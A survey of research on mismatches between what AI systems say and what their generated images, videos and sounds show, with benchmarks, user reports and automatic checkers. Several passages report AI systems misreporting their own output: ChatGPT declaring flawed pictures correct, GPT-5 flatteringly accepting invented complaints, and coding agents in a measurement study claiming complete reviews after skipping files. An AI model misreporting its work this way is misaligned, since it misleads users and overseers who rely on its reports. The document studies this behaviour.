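| HeyGen | 98.8 | 99.1 | 96.1 | 84.8 |
| Avatar-O | 98.7 | 99.5 | 95.9 | 80.8 |
| Vidu | 99.3 | 98.2 | 93.1 | 70.1 |
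| LiveAct | 98.6 | 96.7 | 90.8 | 24.9 |
| MiniMax | 96.6 | 97.1 | 88.1 | 61.3 |
| Seedance | 96.1 | 94.4 | 74.2 | 67.6 |

The Seedance system lost about 26 points for agreement. About 4% of its spoken claims and 6% of its visual claims were false, which would explain only about 10 of those points even if each false claim had caused a mismatch in a different unit of narration. This comparison is rough because claims and units of narration are not equivalent, but it suggests that most of the loss came from true speech over visuals that were either true but unrelated or missing. Visual quality did not reliably predict agreement. LiveAct's videos looked by far the worst, but their speech and visuals agreed much better than Seedance's.

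MiniMax and Seedance generate the charts as part of the video, while the other four systems place the presenter in front of a chart prepared beforehand. That probably helps explain why those four score highest for agreement, though the systems also differ in other ways. An empty screen lowers the score as much as a contradiction does, so a score of 74.2 doesn't mean that a quarter of the narration contradicted the screen.

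A mismatch can also occur when a presenter gives the right figure in front of an accurate chart but points at the wrong bar. To test for this, the evaluator first uses the speech to identify which object the presenter means, finds it on screen, and only then looks at the hand. Otherwise the gesture might influence which object the evaluator thinks the presenter meant.

Avatar-O's presenter pointed at something during 95% of the references that the evaluator could assess, but scored only 50 out of 100 for pointing at the right thing. Seedance scored 21 and MiniMax 5. The presenters in the other three systems made no pointing errors because they never pointed, which is the same loophole as the generic "Here is your picture".

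Viewers didn't seem to mind the lack of pointing very much. In a study with 26 participants, HeyGen's videos came last of four for visual guidance but second for how well they explained the subject. Only eight participants finished their questionnaire, and Zhang and colleagues ran no significance tests. Participants rated the explanations but weren't tested on them, so the study doesn't establish whether pointing at the wrong place leaves people with a wrong belief.

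### Science videos and data videos

*VideoAgent* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures agreement in videos that explain research papers by how similar the frames are to the words spoken over them. The software groups near-identical frames into segments, transcribes the speech, and assigns each sentence to the segment during which the narrator speaks it. An *embedding model*, the kind of software that measured drift in the Telephone Game, then scores how similar the frames and the transcript are, from 0 to 1. GPT-4o separately grades how well the visuals keep up with the concepts in the narration, from 0 to 10.

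The two measures can give opposite rankings. Videos from Pictory, a commercial service, had the highest similarity (0.643) but the lowest grade from GPT-4o (4.42), while Google's NotebookLM had a similarity of 0.102 but a grade of 6.33. Pictory illustrated the papers with realistic scenes unrelated to their figures and tables, so its high similarity is weak evidence of a good match.

Similarity scores are particularly poor at catching wrong details. If a narrator says "Accuracy rose to 91%" over a chart whose bar reaches 19%, the score would probably be about as high as if the chart were right, because the frame and the sentence are both about accuracy and both contain a percentage. To catch the error, a checker has to read the number off the chart and compare it with the one in the sentence, as VisualTalk-Bench's comparison of information is meant to do.

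GPT-4o's grade also has problems. It gave the talks recorded by the papers' own authors 5.37, about a point less than NotebookLM's videos. Yet people who watched the authors' talks answered 90% of multiple-choice questions about the papers correctly. Human speakers often leave a slide up while they digress, and a strict judge may count that as poor coordination even when it doesn't harm the audience.

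The quiz also gives a rough indication of how much irrelevant visuals reduce an audience's understanding. Sixteen graduate students answered 87.5% of the questions correctly after videos from Liang and colleagues' system, which reuses the figures in a paper, and 74% after Pictory's. The videos also differed in their narration, so the pictures may account for only part of the gap.

*Data videos*, which combine animated charts with a voice-over, should be easier to check because the correct numbers are in a table. *DataMagic* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 109 of them, using Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade each video from 1 to 5 on intent, insight, narrative, animation and aesthetics. None of the five grades specifically measures whether the narration matches the chart. A contradiction might lower the grade for insight or narrative, but a reader couldn't identify it from the score.

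Xie and colleagues examined how language models fail when they write the code for a whole video in one go. They describe "blind narration", in which the narrator analyses a trend while the screen is black or still shows the previous scene. Their own system avoids this by tying each animation to a numbered segment of the narration instead of a time in seconds. An instruction might amount to "when segment 3 begins, highlight the bar for March". Speech software then produces the narration, and the system calculates when segment 3 begins. If someone rewrites the script, the timing of the highlight changes to match.

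The average grade for animation rose from 1.84 to 4.03 with this system, which also plans the video in several stages. But the link between narration and animation controls only the timing. If the narration in segment 3 gives the wrong figure for March, the system will still highlight the March bar at the right moment, but the bar will show a different figure.

### Sound and picture from one model

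Some video models generate sound and video together. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Joint Audio-Video Generation Models Understand Physics?*, tested seven of them with a benchmark called AV-Phys Bench. Its prompts describe events in which the sound should depend on what happens on screen. For example, music should get louder when a hand turns up the volume knob, and a ringing alarm clock should become muffled when someone shuts it in a foam-lined box.

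For each prompt, the researchers wrote yes-or-no statements about the picture, the sound and the relation between them. The statements about the relation cover four things: whether the sound follows from its visible cause, whether it comes at the right time, whether it comes from the right place, and whether it belongs to the object on screen. Three people judged every clip, and a clip passes only if the majority answers yes to every statement. These are the results for the four best models on 268 ordinary prompts:

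| Model | Shows what the prompt describes (%) | Has the sounds the prompt describes (%) | Sound and picture fit the same event (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 94.0 | 93.3 | 75.0 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | 92.5 | 84.0 | 55.6 |
| Veo 3.1 | 87.7 | 85.4 | 42.2 |
| LTX-2.3 | 51.9 | 56.7 | 23.9 |

Veo 3.1 usually produced the right visuals and the right sounds, but they formed one believable event in fewer than half of its clips. The last column is harder to interpret for LTX-2.3 because the model often failed to show the event at all, which left the sound nothing to match. The prompts also concentrate on difficult physics, so a user who asks for a person talking to the camera might see far fewer failures.

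A user may also ask for a mismatch between sound and picture. Another 53 prompts ask for impossible events, such as a cat that barks like a dog in perfect time with its lips. A model that made the cat miaow would match the sound to the picture but fail the request. Seedance 2.0 met all the physical requirements, including the requested violation, in 21% of these clips, compared with 66% for ordinary prompts.

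A detailed prompt can make sound and picture agree even if the model never coordinates them. If a user asks for an electric guitar, the model can draw a guitar and generate the sound of a guitar by following the same instruction twice. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Co-Generation*, therefore left the choice open, with prompts such as "A person is playing a musical instrument." They define *intrinsic jointness* as the probability that sound and picture settle on the same answer. If *c* is the prompt, *zᵃ* the instrument in the sound and *zᵛ* the instrument in the picture, then

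J(c) = Pr(zᵃ = zᵛ | c)

As on XTC-Bench, some agreement will arise by chance. The researchers estimated how much by pairing the sound of one clip with the picture of another made from the same prompt.

They tested four open models, generating 100 clips for each prompt and using software to identify what was playing, speaking or calling. With the vaguest prompts, agreement between sound and picture was close to chance in most of the models. In a related test, one clip showed cattle on a hillside, but the soundtrack had chickens clucking. Another showed a person playing a zither, but the soundtrack had a flute. In each clip, the sound and the picture both fit the prompt, so checking them against it separately would have found no error.

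Jung and colleagues also gave one half of the model a specific prompt and the other half a vague one. When only the picture half of LTX-2.3 got the specific prompt, the sound matched its subject 70% as often as when both halves got it. When only the sound half got it, the picture matched the subject only 26% as often. So some information passes between the halves, mainly from picture to sound.

Sound effects don't usually assert anything, so a clucking cow isn't a false statement. But a pipeline system that writes "Here are five people" without checking its image is also following the same request twice, once in words and once in the picture. The text and image will tend to match when the request is detailed and differ when it leaves more open. A benchmark of long, precise prompts may therefore overestimate how well a system coordinates its outputs in everyday use.

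### Timing errors and contradictions

A chart that appears ten seconds late and a chart that shows the wrong trend may get the same score, but they mislead people in different ways and need different repairs. Suppose a narrator says "Sales fell in March":

| What is on screen | Problem | Would shifting the soundtrack fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| The correct chart, ten seconds late | Timing error | Yes, unless the shift upsets other scenes |
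| A chart in which sales rise in March | Contradiction | No |
| No sales chart at any point | Missing evidence | No |

The question in the last column suggests a simple test. An evaluator who finds a mismatch can compare the sentence with the frames shortly before and after it. The error is in the timing if the sentence fits one of those frames, and in the content if it fits none of them and a relevant chart is on screen. The test would need to allow for intended delays, such as the gap between a flash of lightning and the thunder.

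VisualTalk-Bench compares each unit only with what is on screen at that moment, and gives late, missing and contradictory visuals the same lowest judgment. The individual statements in AV-Phys Bench distinguish a late sound from the wrong sound, but the published score for sound and picture combines them. Jung and colleagues measured timing and content separately. They trained two models to coordinate the content of sound and picture, and tested each on three benchmarks. Agreement in content improved in all six cases, while synchronisation improved in four and got worse in two.

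## Observations of products in use

Most benchmarks leave out what a chatbot writes under its picture and what it writes after the user points out a mistake, but people who use ChatGPT and Gemini have recorded both. They chose their own examples, often because something had gone wrong, so their records can show that a failure happens and that it can persist after correction, but not how often it happens.

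### Claims of success under wrong pictures

The fullest record comes from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who gave ChatGPT 17 requests for pictures with an odd feature, such as a violin with no bridge (*Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, 2024). ChatGPT was then a pipeline system that drew with DALL-E 3. If a picture was wrong, Davis usually described the mistake and asked again, up to three tries in most cases. He published ChatGPT's replies in full, with notes on the pictures.

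| Request | ChatGPT's last claim about the picture | What the picture showed |
|---|---|---|
| Rabbit with four ears | It "now clearly has four distinct ears" | Wrong on all three tries, though the ears got larger |
| Rabbit with human ears | "a rabbit with distinctly human ears" | Ears much more like a rabbit's |
| Violin with no bridge | "the bridge removed" | A bridge, in three almost identical pictures |
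| Person with the parts that hold things in purple | "only the hands highlighted in purple" | Purple throughout |
| Bicycle with green wheels, the rest white or metallic | "only the wheels in green" | Still wrong on the third try |
| Gold aeroplane with purple wings | "purple wings and an entirely gold body" | Correct, if the stabilisers count as wings |
| Deer with two heads | "the two-headed deer in a mystical forest setting" | Correct |

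Davis's record contains 42 replies with both text and a picture. The text in all 42 describes the picture as what he had asked for, but according to his notes, at least 30 of the pictures were wrong. Someone who read only the text could not have known that the deer had succeeded and the rabbits had failed.

Thirty out of 42 is not an error rate for ordinary use. The requests date from 2022, when Davis and Gary Marcus were testing image generators on the parts of objects. Marcus and Davis (2024) recall in *Don't Ride This Bike!* that DALL-E 2 could almost never draw such parts as requested. Repeating only the requests that failed also fills the record with the hardest ones.

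The claims sometimes became firmer while the pictures stayed wrong. The first reply about the rabbit used the phrase "human ears", the second "human-like ears" and the third "distinctly human ears". The first phrase could just be repeating the request. "Distinctly" is harder to excuse, because Davis hadn't used the word and it only makes sense as a description of the ears in the picture.

ChatGPT gave up only once, after Davis's second complaint about the purple figure, when it replied that the tool had failed to process the latest image. Davis credits it for stopping, but calls its failure to recognise when it is in trouble one of its major failings. Even in this reply, ChatGPT reported a technical fault and did not say that a picture was wrong.

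In a second report with the same title, Davis (2025) repeated the requests in July 2025, after OpenAI had replaced DALL-E 3. The number that ChatGPT couldn't satisfy in three tries fell from 11 to four. Some of the remaining failures concerned details he had added along the way, such as a bicycle's second pedal. He also noticed that ChatGPT no longer wrote a description of each picture. Without descriptions, ChatGPT would make fewer false claims about its pictures even if it never checked them, so a researcher who counted only mismatches could mistake a change of style for better checking.

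A model can admit an error in its image and then repeat it, as ChatGPT did in an exchange from July. Davis complained twice that coffee would pour out of the cup it had drawn, which was full of holes. ChatGPT agreed, called its picture "a visual contradiction" and offered to draw a cup with a solid inner liner. The next picture showed no visible liner, and coffee would still have poured out of the cup.

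As of May 2026, no one had rerun the trials Davis lists in his *Reports on Informal Experiments*, and the evidence on newer models is more scattered. Keleher, in *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can't Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want*, asks every new image generator for a spider without its left front leg. Gemini detected that it had failed, but its spider still had eight legs. OpenAI's Images 2.0 left off the wrong leg, and attempts to correct this produced a spider with five legs and a fragment of another leg floating in space. Someone more skilled at prompting later got the right spider after a few attempts, so the model could draw it.

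A picture can also supply false evidence for a claim. In *Where's the raccoon with the ham radio?*, Willison (2026) asked for a crowded puzzle picture with a raccoon hidden in it, and he couldn't find the raccoon in two of the results. A reader gave one of these pictures to ChatGPT and asked it to circle the raccoon. ChatGPT returned a version with a red circle around a raccoon that was not in the original. A user who saw only this version would conclude that the original contained a raccoon.

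### Wrong labels and wrong replies

In many of the best-known failures, words inside the picture are wrong, but the reply underneath may still describe the picture accurately. The linguist Mark Liberman collected several cases on the blog Language Log after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

For Language Log's *Chain of thought hallucination?* (2025), Liberman asked GPT-5 for a map of the United States with each state named. The map labelled South Carolina "SOLTH CARRUNA", although GPT-5 wrote a correct list of the states with their capitals and areas. He then asked for a timeline of the presidents, which included an "EDWARD WIERDL". This time GPT-5's reply stated that the timeline contained "incorrect and fictional names" and offered to try again. The reply was accurate, but GPT-5 still couldn't fix the timeline, and Liberman gave up after the eighth version.

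Language Log's *More on GPT-5 pseudo-text in graphics* (2025) describes Liberman's attempts to get a picture of a student beside a stack of books from GPT-5. GPT-5 accurately quoted its own misspellings, including "Tohi Morrison", and proposed adding the authors' names afterwards as an error-free overlay. The first result had "SMAKESPEARE" on one spine. The next picture was correct, though Liberman hadn't mentioned the misspelling. A reader, Laura Morland, commented that she had asked for five adults around a table and got seven, and once ten. One attempt had the right number of people, but their legs were missing.

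In *GPT 5.0 Doesn't Understand But Is Eager to Please* (Mind Matters, 2025), the economist Gary Smith, a critic of language models, describes GPT-5 mislabelling a drawing and then giving wrong replies about the labels. He had asked for a labelled possum but, after a typing error, got a posse of cowboys. The labels for "ear" and "shoulder" pointed at hats, and one reading "FAND" pointed at a knee. The "foot" label was correct, but when Smith asked why it pointed at a shoulder, GPT-5 congratulated him on spotting the mistake and offered to fix it. It agreed with several more invented complaints, and one "cleanup pass" it offered left the drawing unchanged.

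Smith's trick casts doubt on other admissions, including the one about the coffee cup. If a model agrees with false complaints as readily as with true ones, its agreement is not evidence that it checked the picture. This is a reason to ask a model about its picture in neutral terms, as MASK did about facts. "Where does the foot label point?" would reveal more about the model's belief than "Why is the foot label pointing at a shoulder?"

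GPT-5's trouble with labels seemed to depend on whether it drew the picture itself. *More of GPT-5's absurd image labelling* (Language Log, 2025) reports that Liberman got badly labelled drawings of a cat and a hand, but a much better result when he uploaded an existing image for labelling. That was a single trial, and a reader pointed out that one label still marked an empty spot as a hand. Another reader suggested having GPT-5 draw the picture and then label it in a separate step, which would at least make it take the finished drawing as input.

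### A map of Africa and a blank photograph

The most public labelling failure came in July 2026, when the US State Department showed a map of Africa at an AIDS conference in Rio de Janeiro. *State Department says it made an unfortunate error when it mislabeled countries* (Hansler, 2026) reports that the map named six countries and that none of the lines from the names led to the right place. Reuters' *US government map of Africa mislabels every country at global conference* (2026) traced the image to OpenAI's tools through a watermark. Nigeria was landlocked in the Sahara, and Ivory Coast was on the wrong side of the continent. The department took "full responsibility" and said a team member had changed the slides in haste.

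One reader of Language Log's *AI image (mis)labelling* (2026) suggested that the coloured shapes were the drainage basins of lakes and rivers, with country names attached. If so, a checker that only counted six names and six regions would have passed the map. It would have needed to know where Nigeria is to catch the error. Reuters did not publish the prompt or the system's reply, so the case is evidence that the labels were wrong and that people failed to check them, but not that the system made a false claim alongside the image.

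Another kind of failure starts from a request that makes no sense. In spring 2026, users found that ChatGPT would "restore" a photograph that nobody had attached. Gangwar (2026), in *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel*, tried the prompt on both chatbots:

| What the user attached | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Replied that no image was attached | Invented pictures |
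| A blank white image | Invented scenes | Returned the white image |

Each product handled one of the two cases correctly. ChatGPT's behaviour varied, though, since other users got pictures from it without attaching anything. These cases are everyday versions of the impossible edits in Draw-or-Decline, which the open models tested there almost never refused.

The prompt specified no questions and "no explanatory text, just the restored image", which discouraged the only honest answer, that there was nothing to restore. The invented pictures therefore came with no written claim, so a checker that compared text with image would have had nothing to compare. The falsehood was presenting the picture as a restoration. When Gangwar questioned ChatGPT, it replied that the result was "a hallucinated scene" and agreed that it should have told him there was nothing to restore.

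### What companies say about checking

OpenAI has advertised a form of self-check since it launched a new image generator on 21 April 2026 with the post *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.0* (2026). With a thinking model selected, the system can search the web, generate up to eight images from one prompt and "double-check its output", according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 With Thinking Capabilities and Better Text Rendering* (2026). Only paying users got this mode at launch. OpenAI also warned that highly detailed diagrams may need further review, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Claims ChatGPT Images 2.0 Can Think* (2026).

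"Double-check" could mean that the system compares the picture with the request, with its own reply, or with both. OpenAI's launch-day safety report, *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), describes the thinking mode as using reasoning and tools to improve the quality of the final image, which suggests a check against the request. The card gives no figures for how often such a check finds or misses an error. The next section covers how well models check their own pictures.

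OpenAI already uses a model to check every finished picture for violations of its content rules before the user sees it. In a test with prompts designed to produce forbidden images, 685 of the 3,112 pictures made without thinking broke the rules, and this check caught 598 of them (87%). The system card doesn't include an overall false alarm rate. Checking every picture is evidently practical, though comparing each one with a detailed reply might take more computation than screening it for forbidden content.

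OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (September 2026) promises faster drawing, more precise editing and more accurate content in images that include real-world information. It doesn't mention self-checking. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports that, with the slower of the two new models, 1.09% of adversarial test prompts led to an unsafe image reaching the user, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. Neither document reports how often the models' text and images fail to match.

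Google's Nano Banana Pro also "thinks" before it draws, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a breakthrough that could fundamentally reshape graphic generation* notes. This may improve the plan, but it can't reveal what the finished picture shows. Google does not appear to publish how often the model's text and images mismatch either.

Even a low error rate would affect many people. OpenAI says its image products generate more than 3 billion pictures a week. If one picture in ten came with a specific claim, and one claim in a hundred were false, users would read 3 million false claims a week. Both rates are invented, because nobody outside the company has the data to estimate them.

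### False reports by coding agents

The closest measured equivalent comes from *agents*, language models that carry out long tasks with software tools and then report to the user. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents asked to review a set of files admit to skipping some. An agent *overclaims* if its final response reports work that its own record shows it didn't do, whatever its intentions.

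Their benchmark has five tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service with 100 files. It works as follows:

1. The researchers plant between one and four defects in the files for each task.
2. The agent reviews the files and writes a report. The prompt asks it to explain how it chose what to cover.
3. Software searches the record for each file. A single line that occurs in no other file is enough for the file to count as opened.
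4. A language model compares the agent's report with the list of unopened files.

Twelve models completed 1,140 runs:

| What the agent did | Share of runs (%) | Planted defects missed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.1 | 32.4 |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 13.3 | 76.8 |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 18.7 | 42.0 |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 35.9 | 58.2 |

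Agents skipped at least one file in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those they misled the user by claiming the review was complete or by not mentioning the skipped files. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that admitted to skipping files missed the most defects, but their users knew the review was incomplete.

Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to make thorough review difficult, and simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. The rates therefore don't apply to agents' work in general, let alone to pictures. When an agent writes its report, its context also includes the record of what it opened, so its false claim of a complete review is closer to "I've checked the picture and all five people are in it" than to "Here are five people."

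One finding is a closer parallel to the rabbit's ears. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a file containing a mathematical proof with a faulty step and asked it to sign the proof off. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model wrote that it had checked the proof line by line, but it restated the faulty step in its correct form, as if the file had contained the standard argument.

AI companies have begun to measure this kind of false report in their system cards, the documents they publish about a model's tests and risks. As Smyth and colleagues recount, Anthropic's cards for the Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from its subagents, the models it delegates work to, without verifying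 them. A pipeline system similarly passes on an unverified claim when it tells a user what the image model has drawn. OpenAI's cards for its two latest image generators have no comparable measure.

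## Tests of automatic checkers, including models checking themselves

OpenAI says ChatGPT can double-check its pictures, but it doesn't publish how accurate the check is. Some researchers have tested other checkers by comparing their scores with people's ratings, usually by calculating a correlation. Others have counted how often a checker is right about individual pictures. Accuracy on individual pictures matters more when a system has to decide whether to send a reply, because a checker can rank pictures much as people do and still approve most of the bad ones.

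The claim "Five people, one in a red hat" contains a number, a colour and a detail that applies to only one person. Different checkers have trouble with different parts of it. The errors in the last column follow from how each type of checker works and are not test results.

| Type of checker | What it does with the claim | An error it could easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity score (CLIPScore) | Measures how alike the sentence and the picture are overall | Four people instead of five |
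| Generated questions (TIFA) | Asks "How many people are there?", "Is anyone wearing a hat?" and "What colour is the hat?" | All five people in red hats, because no question asks how many hats there are |
| One yes-or-no question (VQAScore) | Asks whether the picture shows the whole sentence, and records the probability of "yes" | Six people, if the probability stays above the cut-off |
| Multimodal judge | Grades the picture and explains the grade | A sixth person half hidden behind someone else |
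| Trained verifier | Answers true or false and names the fault | A fault unlike those in its training data, such as two people merged into one body |
| Object detector | Draws a box around each person and hat, and counts the boxes | A red hat lying on the table instead of on someone's head |

### Three early checkers

CLIPScore dates from 2021 and relies on CLIP, a pair of neural networks that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. One network turns the sentence into a list of numbers, *t*, and the other turns the image into a list, *v*. The score depends on the angle between them:

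CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(t, v), 0)

The cosine is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The multiplication by 2.5 is only there to stretch the scale, because the cosine for a real image and its caption is seldom much above 0.4. Suppose a picture of five people had a cosine of 0.30 with the claim and a picture of four had 0.29. Their scores would be 0.75 and 0.725, and you could not tell from the second score that a person is missing.

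According to *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (2024), TIFA (2023) uses the language model GPT-3 to turn the text into multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions with expected answers, and a vision-language model then answers them from the image. The score is the share of answers that match the expected ones. For a picture of four people, one in a red hat, the answers to two of the three questions in the table would match, and the mismatched answer would show what was wrong.

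The result depends on which model answers the questions. *TIFA* (2023) reports rank correlations above 0.6 between scores from different question-answering models, which still allows considerable disagreement. People who answered the same questions agreed closely (0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the questions were mostly clear.

VQAScore, from 2024, asks a single question: "Does this figure show {text}? Please answer yes or no." The score is the probability that the model gives to "yes":

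VQAScore = P("yes" | image, question)

The model reads the whole sentence at once, so it can take into account that only *one* person should have a red hat. But a low score doesn't show which part of the sentence the image fails to match, and someone has to choose the cut-off.

*Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024) introduced VQAScore and reports that it agreed with people better than rival methods did on all the text-to-image benchmarks tested. *Multimodal Language Models as Text-to-Image Model Evaluators* (2025) reports that, on 800 images, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.71 for VQAScore and 0.46 for TIFA. The images came from five generators that are now very old, and their errors were probably easier to spot than those of current models. *DynEval* (2026) shows examples in which TIFA's scores differ substantially from people's ratings,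 though the examples come from researchers promoting a newer checker.

### Multimodal judges

A multimodal judge can grade almost anything its instructions describe, but the grade depends on those instructions. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this effect in *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable*. They generated 6,240 images of things to count, including chairs, dresser drawers and clover leaflets. A person recorded whether the objects in each image were clear enough to count and, if so, how many there were. Several judges then examined 2,280 of the images under different instructions.

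One prompt asked for a dresser with six drawers, and people counted six in the picture. One judge also counted six when asked only for a number, but it rejected the same picture when the instructions allowed it to call an image unusable. Another judge counted too few drawers.

The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Two people who judged the same 280 images had a kappa of 0.84 on whether each image passed. Across 20 combinations of automatic judge and instructions, the average kappa with the human labels was 0.54.

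Some combinations passed almost the same share of images as people did but disagreed about which ones. This can happen when a checker rejects ten good images and approves ten bad ones. Researchers can correct the overall rate for a checker's known errors, but that doesn't help a user who received one of the ten bad images.

The judges' errors also distorted comparisons between generators. Every combination understated the difference people found between the two main generators, by 7.5 to 25 percentage points. When Li and colleagues added a third generator, all four setups they tried ranked it and one of the first two in the opposite order from people.

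Stronger commercial models did not solve the problem. On clover pictures that people considered countable, GPT-5.5 gave the right number about 60% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the human labels less often than GPT-5.5. Both companies have since released newer models. The researchers chose clovers because they were hard to count, so counting five people at a table should be easier, unless they overlap.

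### A trained verifier

Developers can also train a model specifically to check pictures. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Universal Verifier as Multimodal Meta-Reasoner*, did this with OmniVerifier, which they built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open vision-language model. Its training set has about 28,000 items, made in two ways:

- **Change the text.** GPT-5 writes a strict description of a complicated image, then alters a detail, for example by adding an object or changing a colour. The original description is a true example and the altered one is false.
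- **Change the image.** Software outlines the objects in an image, and an image generator repaints one of them. The description of the original is now false of the new image.

For the claim about five people, the first method might change "red hat" to "green hat", and the second might paint one person out of the image. The researchers then had another model attempt each item ten times and kept the items it got right at least six times. They trained OmniVerifier by reinforcement learning, giving most of the reward for a correct "true" or "false" answer and the rest for following the required format.

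The procedure produces precise labels with little effort, but the faults are deliberate changes to single details. Image generators also make faults that nobody would think to request, such as an arm that belongs to no one. Removing items that another model failed on may have removed some of the hardest ones along with the mislabelled ones.

To test the result, Zhang and colleagues built ViVerBench, a benchmark of 3,594 true-or-false questions in 16 categories. Half of the correct answers are "true", so guessing scores 50%.

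| Task | People (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) | GPT-5 (%) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained (%) | OmniVerifier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are the described objects there? | 93.8 | 76.3 | 69.6 | 53.1 | 72.8 |
| Do they have the right attributes? | 94.0 | 75.0 | 73.7 | 59.1 | 71.1 |
| Are they in the right places? | 98.8 | 87.5 | 72.5 | 50.4 | 74.2 |
| Do marks on the image give the right count? | 91.8 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 46.7 | 56.6 |
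| Does the path through the maze avoid walls? | 99.7 | 58.0 | 50.7 | 52.7 | 56.3 |
| Does the formula match its code? | 70.6 | 79.9 | 87.6 | 74.2 | 91.2 |
| All 16 categories | 93.2 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 57.0 | 65.3 |

Training helped most with objects and positions, and much less with mazes. In a separate experiment, training only on objects also improved the checking of charts and formulas, while training only on mazes improved almost nothing else. Overall, people were far better than any model, but they did worse than most models at the tedious task of comparing a printed formula with its code.

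An accuracy of 65.3% is too low for checking every picture. Suppose OmniVerifier were equally accurate on matching and mismatching pictures, and 100 out of 1,000 pictures didn't match their text. It would flag about 65 of the mismatching pictures and 312 of the matching ones. ViVerBench is deliberately difficult, so OmniVerifier should do better on ordinary requests. But a benchmark that reports only accuracy can't show how many errors are missed faults and how many are false alarms.

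OmniVerifier can still be useful for revising images. In the researchers' loop, an image model draws a picture and OmniVerifier judges it. If the judgment is "false", OmniVerifier writes an editing instruction and the image model makes the edit. This repeats up to ten times. One prompt was for an image of the city that hosted the 2008 Summer Olympics. OmniVerifier's first instruction was to show Beijing in the background, and its second was to change "2018" on the sign to "2008". The edited sign apparently read "208", and a third edit corrected it.

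These are the overall scores on two benchmarks, each out of 100:

| Image model and checker | GenEval++ (arrangements of objects) | T2I-ReasonBench (prompts that need reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image, no checker | 67.5 | 55.5 |
| Qwen-Image, untrained checker | 68.2 | 57.4 |
| Qwen-Image, OmniVerifier | 71.8 | 59.2 |
| GPT-Image-1, no checker | 68.9 | 76.8 |
| GPT-Image-1, untrained checker | 69.3 | 77.8 |
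| GPT-Image-1, OmniVerifier | 72.1 | 79.3 |

The gains are real but small. The GenEval++ scores for each category are multiples of 2.5 points, which suggests 40 prompts in each of the seven categories. If so, OmniVerifier helped Qwen-Image get 12 more pictures right out of 280. On the reasoning prompts, about half of Qwen-Image's gain came from having any checker at all.

The untrained checker also lowered Qwen-Image's counting score from 90 to 85, which would be two pictures out of 40. That is too few to prove much, but it fits the worry that a poor checker will "correct" pictures that were already right. Revising one picture repeatedly worked better than drawing ten and choosing the best (71.8 against 69.3 for Qwen-Image), and took about half the time.

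### Video and sound

In *Omni-Judge*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a general model could replace human raters for videos with sound. They gave 300 prompts to the video models Sora 2 and Veo 3, and six doctoral students rated the clips from 1 to 5 on nine aspects. Qwen3-Omni, a model that takes in text, video and sound, rated them on the same scale. These are the results for Sora 2 on the four aspects that concern agreement with the sound:

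| Aspect | Average rating from people | Average rating from the judge | Judge's rank correlation with people | Best older measure's rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound fits the action | 4.01 | 4.18 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Sound fits the prompt | 3.82 | 2.52 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| Sound, video and prompt all fit | 4.02 | 4.73 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Sound and action are in time | 3.41 | 4.37 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

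Liang and colleagues conclude that the judge does well on questions of meaning and poorly on timing. Their conclusion about meaning holds for Sora 2's clips but not for Veo 3's, where an older measure had a higher rank correlation with people's ratings than the judge did on all four aspects. All the correlations are low, partly because people rated most clips similarly, which left little variation for any measure to track.

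The judge also scored timing too high, by almost a whole point for Sora 2. The researchers attribute this to how few frames it examines per second. At two frames a second, it can easily miss that a door slams a quarter of a second late.

AVC-Reward is a checker trained for this job. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AVC-Reward*, started from a version of Qwen3-Omni and taught it to work in five steps:

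1. List the events in the soundtrack alone, and label each sound as part of the scene, voice-over or background music.
2. List the events in the video alone.
3. Look for visual evidence of each sound that needs it.
4. Look for the expected sound of each visible event.
5. Score the overall story, the timing and the details from 0 to 1.

Labelling the sounds prevents some false alarms. A narrator doesn't need moving lips on screen, and a dog can bark out of view, but a glass that shatters silently is probably an error. The model learned the steps from about 8,000 worked examples and then learned from about 10,000 more to match people's scores.

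Three people scored each of 706 test clips. Wu and colleagues took pairs of clips whose human scores clearly differed and checked how often each method picked the one people had scored higher. Guessing would be right half the time. AVC-Reward was right 72.8% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the model it started from and 61.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Agreement between people was 92.0%.

A simple program that matches sudden sounds with sudden movements scored 67.4%, better than Gemini. Over all pairs, including the close ones, it almost matched AVC-Reward (57.7% against 58.6%). Wu and colleagues also wrote the scoring scheme that both the checker and the human raters used, which probably favours their checker. No checker in this comparison was close to good enough to replace a person for video and sound.

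### When a model checks its own picture

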